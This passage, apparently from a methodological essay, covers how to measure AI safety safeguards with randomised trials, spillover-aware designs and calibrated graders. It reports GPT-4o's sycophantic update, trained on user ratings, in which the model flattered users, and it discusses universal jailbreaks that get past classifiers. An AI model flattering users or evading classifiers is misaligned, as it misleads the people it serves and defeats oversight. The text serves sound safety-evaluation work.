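Some safeguards are meant to prevent events so harmful that nobody would let enough of them happen to measure the safeguard's effect. To show with 80 per cent power that a classifier halves the number of mass poisonings carried out with a chatbot's help, an experiment would need about 47 poisonings in the control arm and 24 in the treatment arm. Enriched sampling reduces the amount of grading required, but not the number of poisonings.

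A trial with no catastrophes proves little. If an event never happens in n independent conversations, the upper 95 per cent limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 100 million uneventful conversations, the true rate could still be 3 per 100 million, or 30 catastrophes a month for a service with a billion monthly conversations. Both arms of the trial would probably have no catastrophes, whether or not the safeguard worked.

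Companies therefore measure something earlier in the chain, such as how often attackers get detailed answers to dangerous questions, and use a model to estimate the rest. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step. With the classifiers in place, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting full help on each step. Otherwise the attacker gets only partial help, and the chance of completing that step falls to 50 per cent. They calculate that the classifiers make success about 100,000 times less likely.

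Nearly all of that reduction depends on treating the steps as independent. Suppose instead that a way round the classifiers works for every step or for none, so that 60 per cent of attackers get full help throughout and the others get only partial help. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from 7.7 to 4.6 per cent, less than a factor of two. The success rate for a single step is the same in both versions. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and say that real steps depend on one another. They also concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject and would create this kind of dependence. To choose between the two versions, a company needs evidence on whether such jailbreaks exist, which has to come from people trying to break the system.

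A live trial can still measure how much such a safeguard burdens its users. If a classifier refuses 0.05 per cent of queries, a test with about 47,000 independent queries in each arm has 80 per cent power to detect that a stricter version refuses twice as many.

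## Spillover between groups

Most of the calculations so far assume that one experimental unit's outcome does not depend on which arm the other units are in. Each unit then has just two potential outcomes, written Y(1) and Y(0) in Neyman's notation. If other units' arms matter too, a unit could have a different outcome under each of the 2ᴺ ways to put N units into two arms, so each user in a ten-user test would have 1,024 potential outcomes.

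When one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, statisticians call it interference, and the effect on units in another arm is spillover. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fertiliser that spreads from one plot into the next. Experimenters can reduce the number of possible outcomes for each unit by deciding which neighbours matter. *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes a model with four outcomes per unit, depending on whether the unit is treated and whether any other unit within a certain distance is. The experimenter then has to assume that effects don't spread beyond that distance.

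### The edges of a plot

On a farm, wind carries spray onto the next strip, and roots cross boundaries too. The Iowa Soybean Association warns that if a strip with plenty of nitrogen lies beside one with little, plants in the edge rows of the poorer strip take nitrogen from the richer one. Drift and roots both make the strips more alike, so the trial underestimates the treatment's effect.

Shade can make two equally productive varieties appear to differ. Suppose a tall wheat and a short wheat would each yield 30 bushels per acre in a field of their own. In a trial with plots six rows wide, the tall wheat shades the outer rows of the short plots, reducing their yield to 27. The outer rows of the tall plots get extra light and yield 33. The tall wheat therefore averages 31 and the short wheat 29. If the farmer weighs only the four middle rows of each plot, both average 30.

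Tanner and colleagues recommend plots as wide as the sprayer or spreader. The farmer first harvests a swath down the centre of each plot and collects no data from the crop on either side, which serves as a buffer. In one convenient layout, the plots are almost twice as wide as the harvester, so nearly half the crop isn't measured. The Iowa Soybean Association suggests wider strips for windy days.

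Insects are harder to contain because they move. In *Assessing the Effects of Pest Management on Nontarget Arthropods*, Prasifka, Hellmich and colleagues (2005) compared insecticide-treated maize plots between 9 and 72 metres wide. They generally found more insects and other arthropods on the leaves in smaller plots. Movement in and out of plots can reduce the differences between treatments, so a trial with small plots may make an insecticide look less harmful than it is. They advise against plots narrower than 9 metres for studies of this kind.

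They also isolated some plots by clearing the vegetation around them, but this changed the counts too. The bare ground seemed to attract some groups of arthropods to the plots and repel others. An AI company could have the same problem if it stopped test participants from sharing conversations with anyone outside the test, because the restriction might change how they used the service.

Counting only the middle of a plot does not work for every species either. *The effect of spatial scale of treatment with dimethoate* reports that, after spraying in English wheat fields, ground beetles, rove beetles and money spiders returned from the edges towards the centre, as they would if they were coming from unsprayed land. Other invertebrates recovered fastest in the middle of the large sprayed areas.

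The right plot size therefore depends on the crop and the species. *Spatial scale of non-target effects of cotton insecticides*, by Bordini, Naranjo and colleagues, reports a two-year trial in Arizona cotton that compared square plots with sides of 12, 18 and 24 metres and got similar results from all three. This is consistent with the maize study, since even the smallest cotton plots were wider than 9 metres.

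### Routes between the arms of an AI service

Distance gives an AI company little help, because any two users may be in contact. Spillover can take at least six routes.

| Route | What may happen | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| People with several accounts | Someone has one account in each arm, and a warning on one changes what they do on the other. | The safeguard's effect looks too small. |
| Shared outputs | A user without the safeguard passes a harmful answer to someone who has it. | Harm outside the service looks too similar in the two arms. |
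| Colleagues in one organisation | Staff copy one another's prompts and working habits. | The arms look too similar. |
| Memory | A note saved in one conversation affects the next, which is in the other arm. | The arms look too similar. |
| Shared computing capacity | Extra checks in one arm slow down replies in both. | The safeguard's cost to users looks too small. |
| Retraining on pooled data | A classifier learns from misuse in one arm and then improves in both. | The safeguard's effect looks too small. |

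A safeguard puts more strain on shared computing capacity as it reaches more people. If it adds 20 per cent to the computing each request needs, a test on 5 per cent of traffic adds only 1 per cent to the total load. Replies may stay fast during the test but slow down for everyone after the full release.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, studies the retraining problem using the example of a video platform. The platform ranks videos by predictions of how likely a person is to finish the video and how long they will watch. A new version gives more weight to viewing time, so its users see more long videos. The platform retrains its prediction models on data from both arms, and because that data now contains more long videos, the recommendations in the control arm change too.

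The company could train a separate model on each arm's data, but a model for a 5 per cent arm would have only a twentieth of the data available after a full release. Si proposes using all the data for both models with different weights. If p is the share of users in the treatment arm, and e(x) is the probability that a data point of type x came from that arm, the weights are:

*treatment model: e(x) / p*
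*control model: (1 − e(x)) / (1 − p)*

Suppose the arms are equal in size and one type of conversation is three times as common in the control arm. Then e(x) is 0.25, so these conversations get a weight of 0.5 when the company trains the treatment model and 1.5 when it trains the control model. Each model then learns from the mixture its own arm would have produced. In Si's simulations, the method had less bias and variance than the alternatives. The method depends on estimating e(x) accurately, which would be difficult for rare kinds of misuse.

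### When misuse moves to the weaker version

Most users have no reason to care which arm they are in, but some deliberate misusers may move to whichever version is easier to misuse. Harm then shifts from the safeguard arm to the control arm. Something similar happens in field trials when tall wheat gets extra light because it grows beside a plot of short wheat.

Suppose a service has 120 harmful conversations per million. A new safeguard would prevent a quarter of them if everyone had it, leaving 90. During a trial, half of the misusers in the safeguard arm move to accounts in the control arm and carry on as before. The safeguard stops a quarter of the misuse by those who stay. The table gives harmful conversations per million.

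| Users with the safeguard | Safeguard arm | Control arm | Apparent reduction | Real reduction across the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 123 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45 | 180 | 75% | 6% |
| 100% | 90 | no control arm | cannot be measured | 25% |

In the 50 per cent trial, 60 of the 120 misusers per million in the safeguard arm move to the control arm, which then has 180. The safeguard stops 15 of the 60 who stay, leaving 45. Comparing 45 with 180, the company would conclude that the safeguard prevents three-quarters of the harm, when a full release would prevent one quarter.

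Putting fewer users in the safeguard arm helps only a little. If that arm has 5 per cent of users, the people who move are a small addition to a large control arm, so the misuse rate measured there is nearly right. But half of the misusers have still left the safeguard arm, so the safeguard appears to have stopped them.

Displacement can continue after a full release if misusers move to another company's service. The rate of harm on the original service would then fall by more than 25 per cent, but some of that harm would have moved to the other service.

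### Keeping the arms apart

One response is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same arm. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested how much difference this makes by running two simultaneous experiments on a change that encouraged people to share videos. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change raised the number of shares by 7.8 per cent when the company assigned users one by one and by 26.6 per cent when it assigned clusters.

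The researchers mapped interactions among about 370 million users and divided the users into 73,340 clusters. Their algorithm is designed to keep people who interact often in the same cluster, while limiting the size of the largest clusters. In the cluster experiment, 90 per cent of video shares between participants stayed within one arm, compared with 50 per cent in the other experiment.

The experiments used a 2 per cent sample of users, so few people in the first control group could have had many friends with the change, and contamination probably explains little of the gap. More likely, people with the change shared more when their friends had it too, because receiving a video prompts people to send one back. Even 26.6 per cent may underestimate the effect of a full release, since only 45 per cent of all shares on the platform stayed within a cluster.

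Randomising by cluster reduces precision, as the design effect implies. After 28 days, the unadjusted comparison in the cluster experiment gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.32 to 0.66 per cent for the change in user retention. Min and colleagues adjusted for earlier behaviour with an extension of CUPED, which cut the variance by 94 per cent and narrowed the interval to between 0.001 and 0.244 per cent.

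An AI company can use organisations or households as clusters, and it may be able to see which users open each other's shared conversations. It usually can't see who exchanges advice on an outside forum, so clustering will contain ordinary spillover between colleagues much better than it contains misuse displaced from one group to another.

In a switchback, the analyst leaves out the data from a period after each switch. This washout period is a buffer in time. It works for a backlog of requests, because the backlog clears, but not for a trick that users remember.

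The company can also exclude border units, such as organisations with staff in both arms, from the analysis. It should identify them from records made before the test, just as a farmer marks out the buffer before seeing the yield. Suppose that in the 50 per cent trial the analyst instead removes the misusers who moved. The rates become 45 and 120, an apparent reduction of 63 per cent. This is still far too high, because the control arm contains equally determined people who had no reason to move.

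If the company counts each person who moved under their original arm, the rates are 105 and 120, a reduction of only 13 per cent. This correctly measures the safeguard's effect on those people during the trial, but underestimates the effect of a full release, when they would have no weaker version to use. To estimate the full effect of 25 per cent, the company needs places where everyone has the safeguard.

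### Varying the share of users who get the safeguard

In a two-level design, the company first assigns each cluster at random to a share, such as 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and then gives the safeguard to that share of the cluster's users, chosen at random. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study a French programme that helped educated young people find work. They assigned 235 local labour markets to shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. After eight months, unemployed people in the programme were more likely than other unemployed people to have found a stable job. But these gains did not last and seemed to come partly at the expense of people outside the programme, so the net benefit was very small.

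Let Ȳ(z, s) be the average outcome for users in arm z, in clusters where a share s of users has the safeguard. The main effects are:

*direct effect at share s = Ȳ(1, s) − Ȳ(0, s)*
*spillover on users without the safeguard = Ȳ(0, s) − Ȳ(0, 0)*
*full-release effect = Ȳ(1, 100%) − Ȳ(0, 0)*

The analyst estimates these effects by averaging the outcomes in each arm of each cluster, averaging those figures over all clusters with the same share, and subtracting one average from another. In the misuse example, suppose the clusters are regions and misusers can move between accounts only within their own region. The direct effect at 50 per cent is 45 − 180 = −135 harmful conversations per million, the spillover on users without the safeguard is 180 − 120 = +60, and the full-release effect is 90 − 120 = −30.

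Aronow and colleagues describe an experiment in Kenya with a similar pattern. Researchers randomly chose villages and gave half of the households in them about $400 each. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours who had received nothing $188, and households in the other villages $217. Comparing recipients with their neighbours gives a gain of $47, but $29 of that comes from the neighbours consuming less than households in the other villages. Aronow and colleagues doubt that the experiment can show what would happen if every household received the money, because no more than half of the households in any village did.

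*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) proves that the estimates are unbiased if nothing spreads between clusters. To calculate a margin of error, the paper also assumes that only the number of treated people in a cluster matters, not who they are. That assumption is doubtful for misuse, because one skilled person who shares a method could matter more than a hundred others.

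Jiang and colleagues compare the layout to a split-plot trial, with the share on the large plots and the safeguard on the small ones, so the direct effect is usually the most precise. The full-release effect comes from comparisons between clusters, and its variance is:

*s₁² / J₁ + s₀² / J₀*

J₁ and J₀ are the numbers of clusters at 100 and 0 per cent, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances among their average outcomes. If regional rates have a standard deviation of 30 per million, the company needs about 16 regions at 100 per cent and 16 at 0 per cent for 80 per cent power to detect the reduction of 30 per million. Measuring spillover as well requires another 16 regions at 50 per cent, which increases the trial from about 32 regions to 48.

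Measuring spillover can require a much larger trial than this. Jiang and colleagues used a trial of health insurance in 436 Indian villages to plan a larger one. To detect an effect of 5 percentage points on hospital visits at the end of the study, the new trial would need 323 villages for the average direct effect and 857 for spillover. The gap is partly because the original trial assigned most villages to the same share, 90 per cent, which left few at other shares for comparison.

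Using very different shares makes spillover easier to detect but the average direct effect harder to measure, as Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, also found. If there turns out to be no spillover, Jiang and colleagues' results imply that the variance of the average effect is larger than under user-by-user assignment by a factor of roughly:

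*(1 − ρ) × (average share) × (average of 1 / share)*

Here ρ is the intracluster correlation. If ρ is small and equal numbers of clusters have shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent, the factor is about 1.2. It rises to about 2.2 with shares of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Both are far below the design effect of about 11 in the earlier example, which assigned whole organisations.

Better assignment can recover some of the lost precision. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) examines a cash-transfer trial that used shares of one-third and two-thirds. It finds that a different design and analysis could increase the effective sample size for estimating spillover by 100 to 250 per cent, while raising the variance of the direct-effect estimate by no more than a quarter.

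*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests of whether spillover is zero for every unit, or below a limit chosen in advance. A significant result is evidence that spillover exceeds the limit for at least some units. As with any difference test, a non-significant result does not show that spillover is small.

### From 5 per cent of traffic to everyone

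Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, separates two effects that people often confuse:

*local effect = outcome if only this person is treated − outcome if nobody is*
*global effect = outcome if everybody is treated − outcome if nobody is*

Felton examines whether social media harms teenagers. In most of the trials, a few people stop using it for some weeks while their friends continue. Felton compares this to one person giving up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. A small benefit to that person would be weak evidence of what would happen if everyone gave up.

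A 5 per cent test of a safeguard comes close to measuring the local effect. This is a good guide to a full release if four conditions hold:

- Users gain nothing by moving to the other arm.
- One user's arm has little effect on what other users do.
- The model, the classifier and the data used to retrain them would be the same at full scale.
- The company has enough computing capacity and staff to run the safeguard for everyone.

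A fixed classifier's wrongful refusals may meet all four conditions. Whether it refuses a nurse's question about overdoses depends on the question, not on how many other people have the classifier. Deliberate misuse fails the first condition and probably the second. People also have little reason to publish ways around a safeguard that most users don't have, so some attempts to defeat it may begin only after the full release. Even a trial that gives the safeguard to everyone in some regions could miss those attempts.

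A company can check the conditions by comparing regions with different shares over the same weeks. If there is no spillover, the rate in each arm should be about the same whatever the share. In the misuse example, the control arm's rate rises from 123 at 5 per cent to 180 at 50 per cent, which is a clear sign of spillover. The safeguard arm's rate is 45 at both shares and doubles to 90 only when everyone has the safeguard, so a company that stopped at 50 per cent would miss this increase.

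The treated share within an experiment may also differ from the treated share of the whole population in which spillover occurs. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80 per cent of the sample, so only 20 per cent of all households were offered it. Similarly, a region where every account has the safeguard is effectively below 100 per cent coverage if misusers there can use accounts registered elsewhere. If half of them did, the company would record 45 harmful conversations per million in that region instead of 90, and would again overestimate the effect of a full release.

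## Measuring harm in live conversations

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with a proper comparison group, yet it began withdrawing the model three days after completing the release. Ratings and behaviour suggested that the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The company gave more weight to the user data than to the testers' vague unease and released the update.

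The ratings were likely to favour the new model whether or not it was safe. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had been trained to get. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model. Similarly, a farmer who judges a fertiliser by how green the leaves are in May can run a perfectly randomised trial and learn little about the harvest.

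Harmful conversations can even get higher ratings than average. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings of real conversations in which a chatbot might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the chatbot seemed to have actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but still above average when it seemed to have distorted their understanding of reality. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a better reply, but a rating is probably a poor warning sign when the user has come to believe something false.

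OpenAI could have measured flattery with little extra work in the test it was already running. If the old model flattered users in 20 per cent of conversations and the new one in 30 per cent, reading about 290 conversations from each arm would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Choosing outcomes before the trial

A company needs one primary measure of harm to decide whether a safeguard worked, and a few others to cover what it leaves out. The plan for an update like GPT-4o's might look like this.

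| Outcome | Possible measure | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (primary) | Share of conversations in which the model endorses a false belief or a reckless plan | The company releases a harmful model because people like it. |
| Burden | Wrong refusals, and tasks that users abandon | A model that argues with everyone looks safe. |
| Longer-term outcomes | What users think of the advice a month later, and whether they followed it | Advice that pleases people now and hurts them later looks good. |
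| Expert reading | 300 conversations from each arm, in random order | Nobody notices a harm that is missing from the list. |

Anthropic gives similar advice to applicants for a $5 million grant programme on measuring users' wellbeing. It asks them to define what counts as a pass or a fail, to test for excessive refusals as well as harm, and to check their graders against experts. It also recommends testing conversations with many turns, since a user in distress may not mention self-harm at first.

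Graders sometimes need to see more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Suppose a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt someone and on Wednesday asks a seemingly ordinary question about knives. A grader who reads only Wednesday's conversation cannot tell that a helpful answer was unsafe. In a trial of these summaries, graders would need Monday's conversation for users in both arms, even though the model would have a note about it only in the treatment arm.

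In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. The company also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is useful evidence about burden, but user preference is the kind of measure that failed to detect the problem in April 2025, and finding no clear difference is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.

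Before anyone sees the data, the company should write down its measures, the length of follow-up and what it will do in response to each result. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes the safeguard look best. If the expert readers find an unexpected problem, the company can delay the release and run another trial with that problem as the primary outcome. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It didn't say how strong such evidence has to be.

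### How grader error hides a rare harm

Once a company has chosen a harm to measure, it needs graders to recognise it. A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. Suppose also that 0.01 per cent of conversations are harmful, and that a safeguard halves that share. The table shows the expected results for a million conversations in each arm.

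| | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| With the safeguard | 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 |

Only about 8 per cent of the flags in the arm without the safeguard mark actual harm. Halving the harm therefore lowers the number of flags by only about 4 per cent, so a company that counted flags would think the safeguard had hardly worked.

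A formula from disease screening, the Rogan–Gladen correction, converts the flagged rate q into an estimate of the true rate p:

*p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)*

Here q is 0.109 per cent, and the formula gives the correct answer, 0.01 per cent. But it is reliable only if the specificity figure is extremely accurate. If the real specificity is 99.92 per cent and the company uses 99.9 per cent in the formula, the estimate is about −12 harmful conversations per 100,000, which is impossible.

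Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error for the corrected rate that includes uncertainty about the grader. If n is the number of conversations graded, and people have checked the grader on m₀ harmless conversations and m₁ harmful ones, the variance is approximately:

*[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²*

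When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters and the middle term is usually the largest. In the example, checking the grader on 10,000 harmless conversations would leave a standard error of about 35 per 100,000, while the true rate is 10 per 100,000. Reducing the standard error to 1 per 100,000 would take about 12 million harmless conversations.

The formula is more practical for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. They calculated the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper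 are related. At the same false-alarm rate of 3 in 94, a grader would wrongly flag about 3,200 of every 100,000 harmless conversations, far too many for studying a rare harm.

Comparing two arms is easier than measuring the rate in either one. If the grader has the same error rates in both, the false alarms cancel on average:

*difference in flagged rates = (Se + Sp − 1) × difference in true rates*

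In the example, the flagged rate falls by 4.5 per 100,000 and the true rate by 5. But the number of false alarms varies by chance, so the gap of 45 flags between the arms has a standard error of about 46, and the company could not distinguish it from noise.

Experts can remove most of that noise by reading every flagged conversation. They would read about 2,100 across the two arms and, if they made no mistakes, confirm 90 as harmful without the safeguard and 45 with it. The gap is still 45, but its standard error falls to about 12. The comparison leaves out harm the grader misses, so it gives the right percentage reduction only if the grader misses the same share in each arm.

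### Calibrating graders against experts

A harvester's yield monitor has a similar problem. It typically estimates yield from the force of grain hitting a plate, and the reading can drift with the grain's flow and moisture. To calibrate it, the farmer harvests several loads at different speeds, weighs each on a scale and adjusts the monitor to match. Expert labels serve as the scale for a model grader, but they are less consistent than scale weights because two good clinicians may disagree about the same reply.

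OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two clinicians agree on 74 per cent of replies and each calls half of them undesirable, kappa is 0.48. If each instead calls a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance, and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair but does not give a figure corrected for chance.

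Having several experts rate each conversation can make the measurement more accurate. Suppose each reply has a right answer, and clinicians make independent mistakes and are as likely to misjudge a good reply as a bad one. If two clinicians agree 74 per cent of the time, each is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right about 94 per cent of the time. If bad replies really fell by 10 percentage points, a single clinician's ratings would show a fall of about 7 points, and the majority's about 9. But if clinicians disagree because the profession has not settled what a good reply is, adding more of them will not produce a right answer, and the company has to choose a rule and state it.

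*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied a model grader developed for a safety test from Spring Health, a mental health company. Three of the company's clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be suicidal. They were unanimous on 75 per cent of the ratings, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The model grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. A consensus of three contains less random error than one person's opinion and is easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model was a better judge than the clinicians.

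A grader can also agree well with humans overall but poorly on the question that matters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three model graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but agreement on individual criteria, such as whether the chatbot validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A company should therefore check its grader on the primary outcome.

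*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates a grader's ability to rank replies from its leniency. A grader that gives every reply one point too many on a five-point scale overstates how good each arm is but still measures the difference between arms correctly. Consistent leniency is therefore a smaller problem for an experiment than poor ranking.

### Combining a few expert labels with many model labels

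Experts are expensive and model graders are cheap, so statisticians have developed ways to use both. In prediction-powered inference, experts label a small random sample and a model grades everything. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), researchers increasingly apply the method to AI evaluation. In the form that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate for one arm is:

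*experts' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate overall − model's rate in the sample)*

Suppose an arm has 20,000 replies to messages about suicide. Experts read 400 of them and find 11 per cent unacceptable. The model flags 15 per cent of the same 400 but only 14 per cent of all 20,000. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of bad replies than the full set, so the estimate should be below 11 per cent. If λ, the weight given to the model's grades, is 0.6, the estimate is 11 − 0.6 × (15 − 14) = 10.4 per cent.

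The method works much like CUPED, with the model's grades in place of users' past behaviour. If the true rate is 10 per cent, and the model has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the 400 expert labels become as informative as nearly 900 would be without the model's grades. The company need not assume that the model is accurate, because a poor grader gets a λ near zero and the estimate then relies almost entirely on the experts' labels.

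Prediction-powered inference helps little when a harm occurs in only 0.01 per cent of conversations. With the grader from the earlier example, it would reduce the variance by about 7 per cent, and a random sample of 400 conversations would almost certainly contain no harm. It works better after a filter has selected the relevant messages.

Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it remains valid when the sample that experts label has a different mix of good and bad replies from the rest of the data, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found prediction-powered inference more precise, as Fiedler notes. A company running its own trial can have experts label a random sample from each arm, which removes the main reason for preferring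 the formula.

Neither method can correct a biased grader without some expert labels.

### When the grader's errors differ between arms

Grader errors are most dangerous when they affect one arm more than the other, because they can look just like an effect of the safeguard. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a model to rewrite chatbot replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator's labels hardly changed, but some safety graders became more likely to pass unsafe replies rewritten as stories. A safeguard that makes a chatbot's tone warmer could similarly mislead a grader.

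Suppose 10 per cent of relevant replies are unacceptable in both arms, so the safeguard has no effect. Suppose also that the grader's specificity is 95 per cent in each arm, but its sensitivity is 90 per cent for the old style of reply and 70 per cent for the new one.

| Method | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 13.5% | 11.5% | 15% |
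| Correction with the old style's error rates for both arms | 10% | 7.6% | 24% |
| Correction with each arm's own error rates | 10% | 10% | None |

Correcting both arms with the same error rates makes the false benefit larger. Fiedler found the same problem in real data when comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

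The cause was that Mistral Large's grades barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure separately for each model, and weakening the conclusion if it is low or differs much between them. A safeguard trial could use the same check, with the figure reported for each arm. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90 to 70 per cent takes about 60 unacceptable replies per arm. If a tenth of relevant replies are unacceptable, experts would have to label about 600 relevant replies in each arm.

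Yield monitors can have this fault too. If a farmer calibrates the monitor on a dry variety of maize and then compares it with a wetter one, part of the measured difference in yield may come from the monitor. Weighing loads of both varieties would reveal the error.

Blinding prevents another kind of unequal error. Graders who know which conversations had the safeguard may expect fewer problems in them, so the company should remove the arm, date and model version from each conversation and mix the arms in random order. Bentley and colleagues hid each chatbot's identity from their clinicians, but each clinician worked through one chatbot's conversations at a time. This order matters little in a study of agreement, but in a comparison of chatbots, clinicians who gradually became stricter would give lower ratings to whichever chatbot came last. The researchers checked agreement after each batch,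 which would not reveal a change if all the clinicians became stricter together.

Sometimes the reply reveals which arm a conversation is in, for example when only one version adds a hotline number. The company can ask graders to guess the arm of each conversation. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and their judgements may reflect what they expected to find. A model grader may also detect a familiar style. Frauen and colleagues list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of model graders, so a grader unrelated to either arm is safer.

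The grading rules, including the written instructions, the grader's model version and the score that counts as a flag, should stay the same throughout the trial. If someone finds a serious fault in the rules, the company can fix it and regrade every conversation from both arms. The company can also put some already graded conversations back in the queue each week to check whether human graders are becoming stricter.

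Having outsiders check the measures can help. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) says that the research organisation's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

### Harmful replies and harm to people

Even a perfect grader of conversations would measure only what the chatbot wrote. The reductions of 65 to 80 per cent that OpenAI reported in October 2025 were in replies that broke its own guidelines, not in harm to users. People sometimes ignore a dangerous reply or come to harm after a good one. A safeguard that adds a hotline number to every sensitive reply could greatly improve the score even if nobody called the hotline.

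Counts of real-world events are not necessarily better. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. A rise could mean that more users were dangerous, that OpenAI was detecting more of them or that it had lowered its threshold for calling the police. A randomised trial with the same referral rules in both arms would remove much of this ambiguity. But 200 referrals split between two equal arms would give 80 per cent power to detect a reduction only if it exceeded a third. A referral is also an action by the company and may not have prevented an injury.

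To measure harm to people, a company would have to assign each user to one arm for months and collect information from outside the chat. With users' consent, it could send questionnaires about mood, loneliness and contact with friends, or ask researchers to link accounts to health records. Questionnaires need far fewer people. About 1,600 answers in each arm are enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If 2 per cent of at-risk users would otherwise have an emergency hospital visit within three months, and the safeguard prevents a tenth of these visits, a trial would need about 73,000 at-risk users in each arm to detect the difference.

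Researchers would also have to follow up people who stop using the service. If a safeguard annoyed the most distressed users and they left for another chatbot, a survey inside the app would reach a less distressed group in the safeguard arm, even if the safeguard had helped nobody. Researchers could avoid much of this error by emailing the survey to everyone in the trial and analysing people in the arm they started in, as long as similar people reply in both arms.

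Because such trials are slow, companies will mostly have to rely on grading replies. Medical researchers similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. They trust this substitute partly because many trials have measured both and found that drugs which lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. An AI company could gather similar evidence by following users' wellbeing in a few of its largest trials and checking whether the safeguards that most improve replies also most improve wellbeing.

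## Keeping a comparison group when withholding a safeguard could hurt people

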